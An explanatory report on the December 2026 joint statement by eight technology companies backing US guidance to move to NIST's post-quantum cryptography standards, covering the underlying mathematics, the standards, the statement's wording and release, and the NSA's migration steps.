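# The December 2026 joint statement by eight technology companies on post-quantum cryptography

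## The encryption the statement asks organizations to replace

On December 2, 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a two-sentence joint statement. The statement, which appears in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), backs a US government call for organizations to adopt a newer set of cryptographic standards as soon as possible. The government made that call the same day, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use.

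The standards come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets cryptographic rules for civilian federal systems. Much of the world's industry also follows its choices. The standards specify post-quantum cryptography (PQC), methods that run on ordinary computers but should also resist attacks by quantum computers. They replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), the public-key methods that nearly every secure connection has relied on for decades.

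### Two jobs in one web connection

Most encryption of bulk data uses a symmetric cipher such as AES, in which the sender and receiver hold the same secret key. Sharing that key is difficult when they have never met and anyone may be listening to their connection. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with pairs of keys, each consisting of a public key that anyone may know and a private key that its owner keeps secret.

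Suppose a customer opens a bank's website. The browser and the bank's server use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. In TLS 1.3, they begin with a step called key establishment, in which each generates a fresh key pair and sends the other the public half. Each then combines its own private half with the other's public half to compute the same secret number. An eavesdropper who saw both public halves cannot feasibly compute that number. Both sides derive symmetric keys from it and use them with AES or a similar cipher to protect everything that follows.

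The browser's connection is now encrypted, but the server at the other end could be an impostor. So the server also sends a certificate, signed by a certification authority, that links a particular public key to the bank's web address. The server then uses the matching private key to sign a digest of the messages exchanged so far. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid digital signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The browser checks both signatures before it sends a password. Phones and laptops use the same technique to confirm that a software update came from the manufacturer.

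*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), NIST's draft plan for the migration, explains that modern protocols use separate keys for signing and key establishment. The signing key lasts a long time, but a key-establishment key usually serves one session, so a thief who steals a bank's signing key next year still cannot read this year's traffic. Someone who can break the mathematics of key establishment can read the conversation, while someone who can break the signature scheme can pose as the bank or send out a malicious update under a manufacturer's name.

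### RSA and the factoring problem

RSA is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who published it in 1977. It can be used for both encryption and digital signatures, and a toy version fits in a few lines.

If the primes are 61 and 53, the modulus is their product, 3233. Subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results gives 60 × 52 = 3120. If the public exponent is 17, the private exponent is the number that, when multiplied by 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. That number is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1. The owner publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps 2753 secret.

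To encrypt the number 65, a sender raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 2790. The owner raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeping only the remainder, and gets 65 back. Signing runs the other way round. The owner raises 65 to the power 2753 and publishes the result, 588. Anyone can raise 588 to the 17th power and see 65 return, which shows that whoever made the signature had the private exponent. (Real systems add padding and hashing, without which RSA is unsafe.)

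An attacker starts with 3233 and 17. Finding 2753 requires 3120, and the direct way to get 3120 is to factor 3233 into 61 and 53. The attacker can then repeat the owner's short calculation, so factoring the modulus reveals the private key. Factoring 3233 is easy because trying the primes in order succeeds at the sixteenth, 53. A 2048-bit modulus has 617 decimal digits, and no publicly known method can efficiently factor such a number on an ordinary computer.

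However, nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) makes this point about public-key cryptography generally. Many schemes have a proof that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

### Elliptic curves and the discrete-logarithm problem

ECC does the same jobs with much smaller keys. A 64-byte public key on the widely used curve P-256 is as strong against ordinary computers as a 384-byte RSA key, according to a table by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST.

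An elliptic curve used in cryptography is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic done modulo 17 (keeping only remainders after division by 17). A rule for "adding" two points always gives another point in the set. Adding the point G = (5, 1) to itself gives 2G = (6, 3), and adding G again gives 3G = (10, 6), then 4G = (3, 1). The private key is the number of copies of G added together, and the public key is the resulting point. Computing the public key from the private key is quick even for enormous numbers, because a computer can double points repeatedly instead of adding one G at a time. Recovering the private key from the public key is the discrete-logarithm problem. This small curve has only 19 points, so one can list them all. P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and the best publicly known general attack needs around 2¹²⁸ steps on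 an ordinary computer. For key establishment, the browser picks a secret number a and sends aG, the server picks a secret number b and sends bG, and both can compute abG.

### What Shor's algorithm does to both

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer solve both problems efficiently. It finds the length of a repeating pattern, and the toy RSA modulus shows why knowing that length is enough to factor a number.

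Take the successive powers of 3 and keep the remainders modulo 3233. The sequence returns to 1 after 260 steps and then repeats. Halfway through, at the 130th power, the remainder is 794. Since squaring 794 must give a remainder of 1, the modulus divides 794² − 1, which equals 793 × 795. Now 793 is 13 × 61, and 795 is 15 × 53. Taking the greatest common divisor of each number with 3233, a quick operation on any computer, yields 61 and 53. (Some starting numbers fail at this stage, 2 among them, and one then tries another.)

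For a 617-digit modulus, the pattern is astronomically long, and ordinary computers have no known quick way to find its length. A quantum computer can put a huge range of exponents into one combined state, compute the remainders for all of them together, and then make the possibilities interfere so that a measurement gives a number related to the pattern's length. The remaining steps use ordinary arithmetic. Repeated addition of points on an elliptic curve has a similar hidden pattern, which a quantum computer can use to find the private count.

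Longer keys are a poor defence because the quantum computer's work grows only moderately with key length. Symmetric ciphers such as AES have no comparable pattern to exploit, and Moody and colleagues do not expect NIST to have to replace AES. No publicly known quantum computer can run the attack on real keys, but estimates of how large one would have to be have been falling.

### Equations with small errors

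The two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on a problem that looks like school algebra. Suppose the secret is s = 4 and t = 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Then 3s + 5t = 13, 6s + 2t = 4 and 9s + 11t = 11. Anyone who has two of these equations can find s and t by elimination.

The owner of the secret now shifts the right-hand sides by +1, −1 and 0, and publishes 14, 3 and 11 instead. Elimination on the first two equations then gives s = 3 and t = 1, which is wrong and misses the third equation by 7. Elimination multiplies equations and subtracts one from another, which multiplies the errors too. With two unknowns, an attacker can still try all 289 possibilities. But ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three sizes, has 768 unknowns, works modulo 3329 and uses errors no larger than 2. Cryptographers call the problem of solving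 such a system "learning with errors" and know of no efficient way to do it on an ordinary or quantum computer.

The published equations can serve as a public key. To send the owner one bit, a sender adds some of them together. The first and third give 12s + 16t ≈ 8. The sender transmits the right-hand side unchanged to send a 0, or adds 8, about half the modulus, and transmits 16 to send a 1. The owner, who knows s and t, calculates that 12s + 16t is exactly 7 and subtracts this from the number received. A difference of 1 is close to zero and means 0, while a difference of 9 is close to half the modulus and means 1. The owner can read the bit despite the small errors because they only have to tell "near zero" from "near half". ML-KEM follows this pattern with extra errors from the sender, and transmits 256 bits from which both sides derive their shared key.

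ML-DSA uses the same kind of equations to let a signer show that they know the secret without revealing it. The signer picks a random mask and hashes the message together with a value computed from the mask to get a challenge. The signer then multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the mask. If the result would leak information about the secret, the signer discards it and starts again. Otherwise, the signer publishes it, and a verifier uses the public equations to check that it fits the challenge.

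The word "lattice" refers to the regular grid of points, in a space of many dimensions, formed by all the right-hand sides that error-free equations could produce. The published values are slightly wrong, so they mark a spot just off one of those points. Finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point nearest that spot.

In an unstructured lattice, every coefficient is an independent random number, while a structured lattice generates many equations from one. If the first equation has the coefficients (a, b, c, d), the next has (−d, a, b, c), and the one after that has (−c, −d, a, b). ML-KEM and ML-DSA build their equations from 256-by-256 blocks of this kind, so 256 numbers determine all 65,536 coefficients in a block. This greatly reduces computation and message size, and is the main reason these schemes are fast enough for everyday use. However, it also gives an attacker a pattern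 to work with.

For a long time, the risk from this structure looked theoretical. The most practical attacks ignore it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits. Anthropic has now published quantum algorithms that exploit the structure, though only for blocks far larger than those in the standards.

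### The NIST standards

NIST opened its search for post-quantum methods in 2016. It announced the first three finished standards on August 13, 2024 (NIST, 2024), and has since been working on two more.

| Standard | Method | Job | Underlying problem | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 | ML-KEM | Key establishment | Structured lattices | Final, August 2024 |
| FIPS 204 | ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | Final, August 2024 |
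| FIPS 205 | SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | Final, August 2024 |
| FIPS 206 | FN-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices (NTRU) | Forthcoming as of May 2026 |
| To come | HQC | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | Selected March 2025 |

ML-KEM is by far the most widely deployed post-quantum standard. Ryan lists support in most web servers and browsers, in the messaging systems Signal and iMessage, and in SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. The signature standards are less common, partly because their signatures are large. Regenscheid gives 384 bytes for an RSA-3072 signature, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 4,595 for the largest. A web connection can carry several signatures, which multiplies the difference.

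SLH-DSA is the conservative choice because it depends only on hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. In the simplest signature of this type, the signer publishes the fingerprints of a list of secret numbers and later reveals some of those numbers, chosen according to the bits of the message. Each list is good for only one message, and SLH-DSA arranges a vast number of these one-time keys in trees so that the signer doesn't have to track which ones have been used. SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices, so a breakthrough against them would not break it. Its drawback is the size of its signatures. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Top Post-Quantum Cryptography Companies and NIST PQC Standards Guide* puts them at 8 to 50 kilobytes and suggests SLH-DSA for high-value, low-volume uses such as long-lived root keys.

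FN-DSA, derived from the Falcon scheme, would bring lattice signatures down to about a kilobyte, but its standardization has been slow. Perlner's 2025 talk, *FIPS 206 Status Update*, described the draft as basically written and awaiting approval. That October, *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE* (Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig, 2025) gave an expected publication date of late 2026 or early 2027. In May 2026, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) still called the standard "forthcoming". One difficulty is that Falcon's signing step uses floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement without leaking information through timing. An organization that wants to move its signatures now can therefore choose between ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for general use.

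NIST has also set a timetable for phasing out the old methods. The 2024 draft of NIST IR 8547 proposed deprecating RSA and ECC at the weakest approved key sizes after 2030 and disallowing both at any key size after 2035. "Deprecated" means an organization may keep using a method but must weigh the risk itself. The final version, from October 2026, is stricter. It deprecates RSA and ECC at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

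### Hybrids and crypto-agility

Lattice cryptography is newer than RSA and has had less time under attack, so many systems run older and newer methods together in a hybrid rather than switching outright. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard from August 2026, defines three such combinations. In X25519MLKEM768, the browser sends an elliptic-curve public key and an ML-KEM public key side by side. The server responds to both, and each side combines the two resulting secrets to derive the session keys. An attacker has to break both components to read the traffic. Similarly, a verifier accepts a hybrid signature only if every component signature is valid.

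Moody and colleagues accept hybrids as a hedge against a flaw in either component, but warn that the added complexity can create security risks and that most hybrids will need a second migration later, to PQC alone. If someone found a practical way to break elliptic curves, a hybrid such as X25519MLKEM768 would still protect its traffic, but it would rely entirely on ML-KEM, with no hedge against a flaw in it.

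NIST defines crypto-agility as the capability to replace cryptographic algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping operations running. This matters because replacement algorithms can fail too. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, had survived years of review when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it on a laptop in 2022. A company that had built SIKE into its products would have had to remove it quickly. Such changes are easiest in a browser that updates itself every few weeks and hardest in equipment whose signature-checking code is permanently fixed at the factory.

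### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today, including the key-establishment messages at the start of each session, and store it until a quantum computer exists that can recover the keys. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asserts adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications in this way.

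Moody and colleagues explain the timing with Mosca's theorem. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years the migration will take and Z the years until a capable quantum computer arrives. If X + Y is greater than Z, the migration has started too late. For example, if a hospital's records must stay private for 15 years, its migration takes 10 and a capable quantum computer is 20 years away, any records it sends under the old methods between years 5 and 10 will become readable while they should still be secret. According to the same NIST account, moving from a new standard to full integration has historically taken 10 to 20 years, so 10 is not a pessimistic figure for Y.

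Replacing signatures is less urgent, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still trusts the method behind it. Nobody can use a quantum computer built in 2040 to impersonate a bank in 2026. NIST therefore gives priority to key establishment. The exception is long-lived devices with fixed signature-checking code, such as industrial controllers and satellites. If they will still be in service when quantum computers can forge signatures, their designers have to build in post-quantum signatures before the devices ship.

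All of this reasoning assumes that the danger comes from quantum computers. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines PQC as a family of algorithms meant to protect against quantum computers' "novel capabilities". A new classical attack on RSA or ECC, one that runs on ordinary computers, would be a separate reason to abandon them. US officials made a similar distinction on December 2, describing the threat from the AI companies' discoveries as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

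The remedy would be largely the same, because ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA do not depend on factoring or discrete logarithms, but the timetable would change. Anyone with a practical classical attack could read stored traffic immediately, without waiting for new hardware. They could also forge signatures immediately, which would remove the argument for leaving signatures until later. How much of this applies depends on which methods the discoveries affect and how badly, and the government has said only that they concern "some cryptography currently in use".

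## What the eight companies said and how the statement was released

The companies disclosed even less than the government did. Their 54-word joint statement does not mention the discoveries or AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each posted it on their own website with identical wording, under the same alphabetical list of the eight companies. No executive's name appears on either copy.

### The wording

The statement opens with "We strongly support the guidance issued by the U.S. government". The government issued two documents that day. In both copies of the companies' statement, the words "guidance issued" link to the agency statement, a joint text from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that calls on industry and government generally to upgrade. The other, an NSA advisory, covers national security systems, which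 few organizations own or supply.

The same sentence also describes the guidance as "urging organizations to move to the algorithms in" NIST's post-quantum standards. By this wording, the government urges the change and the companies support it. News reports tended to blur this distinction. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*, wrote that the companies themselves "urged" organizations to change their encryption. Reuters, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *US Tech Companies Tell Organizations To Migrate To Advanced Encryption ASAP* (2026), called the statement an "extraordinary late-night call". ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) is closer to the text, since it describes companies supporting a government call. The practical difference is small, because a company that strongly supports a request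 presumably wants people to act on it. But readers would expect a company issuing its own warning to give evidence for it, whereas a company endorsing official guidance can leave that to the officials.

The phrase "the algorithms in" the standards is also too loose to tell an engineer which algorithms to choose. The companies did not name any of the three finished standards or express a preference among them. They took no position on whether to replace key establishment before signatures, as NIST advises, or whether to use hybrids.

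The guidance, as the companies summarize it, also asks organizations to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible". Taken literally, "as soon as possible" describes when organizations should speed up, not when they should finish. A hospital group that doubled its migration team next month would meet that request, even if the work then ran well into the 2030s. Most readers will have understood that organizations should complete the move as early as they can, but even then each organization decides for itself what is possible.

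The companies describe their own conduct only in the closing sentence, which says they are "working to support organizations and governments" as these make the change across the internet. The present tense makes this a claim about existing work rather than a promise of new work. The claim is believable because an organization cannot complete this migration alone. A bank's server can use ML-KEM only with browsers that also support it, and these companies control much of both ends. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that other organizations build on, and Apple, Google and Microsoft also make browsers and operating systems. However, "working to support" could cover anything from giving away migration tools to selling consulting services, and the companies named no specific product, program or budget.

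### An endorsement, not a pledge

The statement is hard to call a pledge, because it is hard to see how any of the eight companies could break it. They set no deadline for their customers or themselves, and they committed no money. They gave no figure for how much of their traffic, or how many of their products, they would convert by a particular date. They did not even commit to moving their own systems.

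Individual companies have gone further on their own. Deutscher (2026), in *Tech giants, AI labs back push to accelerate post-quantum cryptography adoption*, reports that Cloudflare moved its deadline for taking its content delivery network off traditional encryption from 2029 to the end of 2027. That commitment binds only Cloudflare. "Endorsement" is the accurate word for the joint statement, and OpenAI used a similar one in its page summary, writing that the companies "back" the US call.

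The companies also gave no reason for the hurry. The agency statement they linked to explains that discoveries by AI companies led to the guidance. Several of the signatories develop advanced AI models, but the joint statement does not say which of them, if any, made the discoveries, or whether all eight know what the discoveries are. A company could have signed because it had received a detailed technical briefing or simply because it already favored a faster migration, so the signatures alone are weak evidence of how serious the findings are.

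### Who signed

Reuters' reporting supports four of the eight names on the two published copies. According to Slashdot's excerpt of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare had posted online about the statement, and Microsoft confirmed to Reuters that it had signed.

Robinson's *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, an early Newsweek story marked as still developing, lists SpaceX as a ninth company. Another Newsweek article, Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists only the eight. Deutscher and Alspach (2026), who both wrote on December 3, after the first wave of coverage, also list only the eight in *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*.

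Robinson may have worked from a different copy of the statement, though the evidence is slight. Her quotation ends with "the Internet", while the Anthropic and OpenAI versions do not capitalize the word. Another signatory could have posted a version with the capital and a longer list of names, but a Newsweek editor could equally have added the capital.

Musk commented on the subject that night. Heffernan (2026), in *Elon Musk*, an article promoting a vendor's quantum-safe software, quotes him as warning that "older protocols are no longer secure" and urging everyone to upgrade. Heffernan presents this as a reaction to the NSA's warning. The quote shows that Musk agreed with the advice, but not that SpaceX signed the joint statement. SpaceX may have been added late, but only one provisional report supports this, so eight is the better-supported number of signatories.

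Several large firms with a stake in the migration did not sign, including IBM, Cisco, Meta and Nvidia. Their absence is weak evidence of their views on the technology. Cisco planned to add ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA to its products in releases between 2026 and 2027, and Meta had drawn up a scale of "PQC Migration Levels" to manage its transition, according to Positive Technologies' *Cisco, Meta, and AWS join the push against post-quantum risks* (2026). The signatories have not explained how they formed the group or whether they invited anyone else.

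### The night of December 2

The agencies issued their statement before the companies did. Oreskovic reports that it came out "earlier on Wednesday", and Paoletto had time that same day to interview a cryptographer by phone about the NSA's warning.

The most precise evidence of the companies' timing is the metadata in Anthropic's web page. It gives the publication time as exactly midnight UTC at the start of December 2, or 7 pm on December 1 in Washington. Someone almost certainly entered the date without a time, since the recorded time would put the endorsement a day ahead of the guidance. The last-modified time is more useful. The page was last edited at 03:17 UTC on December 3, or 10:17 pm on December 2 in Washington, though it could have gone up somewhat earlier.

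A post on X by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, supports a release at about that hour. In it, Prince wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing. The post's ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 10:25 pm Eastern, eight minutes after Anthropic's last edit.

| Eastern time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2, earlier in the day | Hour not established | The agencies issue their statement |
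| Dec 2, 10:17 pm | Dec 3, 03:17 | Anthropic last edits its page |
| Dec 2, 10:25 pm | Dec 3, 03:25 | Prince posts on X |
| Dec 3, 2:48 am | Dec 3, 07:48 | Time stamp on Oreskovic's report in Fortune |
| Dec 3, 7:34 am | Dec 3, 12:34 | ABC News updates its wire story |
| Dec 3, 10:15 am | Dec 3, 15:15 | CRN publishes Alspach's report |
| Dec 3, 4:06 pm | Dec 3, 21:06 | SiliconANGLE publishes Deutscher's report |

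AppleInsider's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic all urge adoption of post-quantum encryption* (2026) puts the release "very late on Wednesday night". That description fits the US East Coast, but it was a little after 7 p.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

The table also shows why many accounts date the statement December 3. When Anthropic made its last edit, it was 3:17 on Thursday morning in London and past noon in Tokyo. Most American reporters also published after midnight, and some dated the event by their own deadline. Deutscher wrote on Thursday afternoon that the companies had backed the government "today" but dated the agency statement to Wednesday, which makes a gap of hours look like a day. Alspach, writing that morning, correctly dated both to Wednesday.

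Nobody has publicly explained the late hour of the release. The companies gave no reason with the text, and Oreskovic and the Reuters report mention the timing without explaining it. Eight companies, several of them direct competitors, agreed on wording within hours of the release of the document they were endorsing, which suggests that at least some of them knew it was coming. Prince's mention of a briefing is consistent with that. This evidence does not show that the government asked for the statement, or that anything happened on Wednesday evening to force the companies to release it before morning.

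### The August letter on cyber defense

Most of the eight companies had signed a much more demanding text three months earlier. OpenAI released that text, an open letter titled "A Call for Collective Action on Cyber Defense", on August 27, 2026. QuNu Labs (2026), which sells data-security products, counted 116 signatories that day. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* gives a total of nearly 130, so more organizations probably joined after publication. SecurityWeek names six of the eight December companies, and TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* adds Amazon. Neither outlet mentions Apple, but both list only some of the signatories. IBM and Cisco signed the August letter but not the December statement.

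TheWrap quotes more than 300 words of the letter, about six times the length of the whole December statement. The signatories gave an explicit reason for acting, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months and that hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure were at risk. They blamed weaknesses such as old bugs, excessive permissions, unpatched software and poor authentication. An organization can fix most of these within its own systems, but changing its cryptography also depends on whoever is at the other end of the connection.

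The signatories asked every organization to treat cyber defense as an immediate concern for its leaders, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and raise its standards for what it buys and builds, including code written by AI. They asked security companies to test defenses continuously against the most capable AI models and to make AI-based protection affordable for operators of critical infrastructure. They asked governments to pay for the defense of essential services that lack the staff or budget, and to impose consequences on attackers. They asked frontier AI companies, which include some of the signatories, to provide responsible access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help for defenders with few resources.

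The December statement has no counterpart to that last set of demands, and the companies ask nothing of themselves in it. But the August letter contained no binding commitments, deadlines or spending targets, as QuNu Labs points out. QuNu Labs has products to sell and goes on to argue that the response must come from elsewhere, but its observation is fair. The firmest promises came from OpenAI alone. According to SecurityWeek, it offered public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators subsidized access to its Daybreak Cyber models. It also offered a program that lets companies have authorized partners test their defenses with its models and report weaknesses privately, and said it would keep publishing security tools and findings. SecurityWeek's headline calls the whole effort a "pledge", which describes OpenAI's three offers better than it describes the other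 signatures.

### Was it a "rare" statement?

Oreskovic and AppleInsider both call the December text a "rare joint statement". Reporters use the phrase freely. The German broadcaster DW had used it for a warning about AI and hacking issued in June by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Paoletto's article quotes Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, as saying it is "quite rare" for the NSA to issue a warning like the one on December 2. He was not discussing the companies.

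At least seven of the eight companies had already spoken jointly about security in August, so "rare" is not a good description of technology companies doing so. Technology companies had also cooperated on post-quantum cryptography before. SiliconANGLE's *AWS, Cisco, Google, Nvidia and IBM join with Linux Foundation* (2024) reports that Amazon's cloud division and Google helped found the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance in February 2024, alongside IBM, Cisco and Nvidia. Microsoft and IBM's quantum division were among the founders of another group, which Digitalisation World's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Coalition launches* describes as promoting public adoption of NIST's algorithms.

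Those groups are standing bodies for long-term technical work, and the August letter was a broad appeal that covered topics from passwords to water utilities. On December 2, a small group of competitors, including Apple, endorsed a single piece of government guidance on the day it came out. None of the earlier efforts combined those features, and to that extent the press was right.

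## The government warnings the companies endorsed

Most of the guidance that the eight companies endorsed is not about cryptography. In the agency statement, which the NSA posted on December 2, the three agencies praise American leadership in Super Intelligence (SI), the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and remind companies in fields from finance to healthcare of their duty to provide secure services. In two consecutive sentences, they report that American SI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect the security of "some cryptography currently in use" and give their "current assessment" that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They say they consulted the companies in reaching this view.

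The NSA released its advisory for national security systems the same day. Valsorda's commentary for cryptography engineers, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), quoted both documents at 2:03 pm Eastern time. The companies' statement therefore followed the government's by at least about eight hours.

### Reading the two claims together

Any account of the discoveries has to fit both sentences. The first excludes results about schemes that nobody has deployed. Its wording would allow ordinary programming errors in cryptographic software, but the agencies probably do not mean those, because they introduce the disclosures by describing how the newest models have solved "previously unsolved problems in the field of mathematics", and because a programming error is fixed with a patch rather than a new algorithm.

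In the second sentence, the agencies deny only that the threat is both immediate and widespread, so it could still be one or the other. An attack that broke the elliptic curve P-256 in 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of about 2¹²⁸ would concern almost every website, but nobody could run it today. If an attack already worked but cost $50 million per key, a foreign intelligence service might pay that for a government's signing key, but no criminal would pay it for a bank customer's password. Valsorda suggests a reading of this sort, in which the attack is barely practical and few organizations have the money to run it. A cheap attack on some rarely used method would also fit the agencies' wording, as would a better quantum algorithm that no existing machine can run.

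The most uncomfortable possibility is that a practical attack exists and only the companies and the government know about it. Officials could still honestly write the same sentence if they believed no adversary had the method, because a method threatens people only once an adversary has it.

If the agencies are right, AI has not given criminals a cheap way to break RSA-2048 or P-256 this month. But their assessment covers only recent SI advances, not anything a foreign government's mathematicians may have found on their own.

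The NSA uses stronger language in its press release for the advisory. It writes that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. This doesn't contradict the agency statement, because a threat can be significant without being immediate and widespread. The NSA was also writing for people whose adversaries have the budgets of intelligence services, and it included the danger from quantum computers in its assessment.

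Valsorda infers from this passage that the discoveries include a classical attack, one that runs on ordinary computers. He argues that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without major progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies mention no such progress. His reading is the more natural one, since "alongside" separates the discoveries from the quantum problem. But an algorithm that needed a much smaller quantum computer would also bring the danger closer, and an official might well describe it as an addition to existing concerns.

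### What the agencies withheld

The passage on the disclosures omits nearly all the details an engineer would want. The agencies do not name the companies or the affected algorithms. They do not say whether the attacks need a quantum computer, how much computation they take, or whether anyone has used them to recover a real key. They give no date for the disclosures and no plan for publishing the findings. They also do not say whether another country might have made the same discoveries.

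Some of this is normal practice. People who find a software flaw usually keep the details private until the manufacturer has had time to fix it, and the NSA writes that the companies acted to "responsibly disclose" what they found. But a manufacturer can often patch a flaw within weeks, while replacing cryptography takes years. The agencies expect the "inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities", including by criminals and adversaries, so other people may use their own models to find the same results long before the migration is over.

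Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to tell which replacements are most urgent. A company that uses P-256 to agree on keys and RSA to sign its software has to replace both, perhaps with only one team.

The public lattice papers that Anthropic released earlier that week do not explain the warnings. Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the agencies were referring to them, and note that the NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural and left the lattice-based standards unchanged. It would be odd to urge everyone to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are both lattice-based, if the lattice results were the main worry.

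### The NSA's six steps

The NSA advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, contains the practical instructions. The agency wrote it for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which are mainly classified networks and systems that directly support military or intelligence work. The NSA sets cryptographic requirements for those systems but has no such authority over hospitals or banks. Its advice can still affect them through vendors, since a manufacturer that sells routers to both the military and banks may prefer to build one version.

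gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists the steps in order:

1. Inventory where the organization uses cryptography.
2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
5. Update software and firmware so that they can use PQC.
6. Triage systems that nobody can upgrade, and watch for weak cryptography that remains.

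For the inventory, operators must record which algorithm each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. In its press release, the NSA adds the mechanisms that devices use to check their firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. This work is slow because much of an organization's cryptography is inside products it bought. The June executive order directs CISA and NIST to publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", which would let software assess what a product contains. They have 270 days, until March 19, 2027, so operators who start their inventories immediately will have to do so without it.

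Upgrading to TLS 1.3 "often delivers immediate risk reduction", according to *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026). One reason is that TLS 1.2 permits a mode in which the browser encrypts the session's secret with the server's long-lived RSA public key. Anyone who later obtains the matching private key can read every session recorded in that mode. TLS 1.3 removed it. The ML-KEM hybrids are also defined only for TLS 1.3, so a server that stays on TLS 1.2 cannot use them.

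The NSA has long preferred PQC alone to hybrids, but the advisory tells operators who need a hybrid key exchange to follow a published internet specification. Valsorda reads this as permission to use X25519MLKEM768, the most widely available option, and as a sign of how much the agency wants to save time. The permission may be narrower, because the standard that defines X25519MLKEM768 also defines a hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024. That hybrid uses the sizes the NSA already approves, and a classified network would be more likely to choose it. Either way, the agency has accepted some extra complexity to save time.

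Steps 3 and 4 belong together because certificates form a chain from the bank's certificate, through the authority that signed it, to a root certificate already on the user's device. Giving the bank a post-quantum certificate achieves little if the browser also accepts old roots, since an attacker who can forge an old root's signature can make a false certificate for the same bank. An organization can therefore convert most of its certificates and still be open to impersonation. Valsorda says of his own migration work that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor remains.

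### Equipment that nobody can patch

A signature check fixed at the factory, part of a device's "hardware root of trust", is normally a strength because an intruder cannot alter it. If the signature algorithm is broken, however, the owner cannot replace the check, and the device will keep accepting forged firmware. An intruder who installed such firmware would control the software that everything else on the machine runs on, including any post-quantum software the owner had installed.

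The NSA therefore wants buyers to specify quantum-resistant firmware signatures before they purchase equipment, and to check that the equipment has enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. It needs this capacity because post-quantum signatures are large. A controller with a few kilobytes free may have room for an elliptic-curve signature but not for an ML-DSA one. For equipment already in service, the agency asks operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

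Replacing devices with factory-set cryptography may be the most expensive part of the advisory. Keenan Skelly of the security firm Divergent Labs, quoted by gHale, says these devices include laptops, routers, firewalls and badge readers, and that most organizations have not budgeted to replace them. The advisory's sixth step calls for triage because nobody can replace all these devices at once. A network operator might retire an exposed firewall this year, isolate an old controller behind newer equipment and leave a badge printer until last.

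### The algorithms to find and remove

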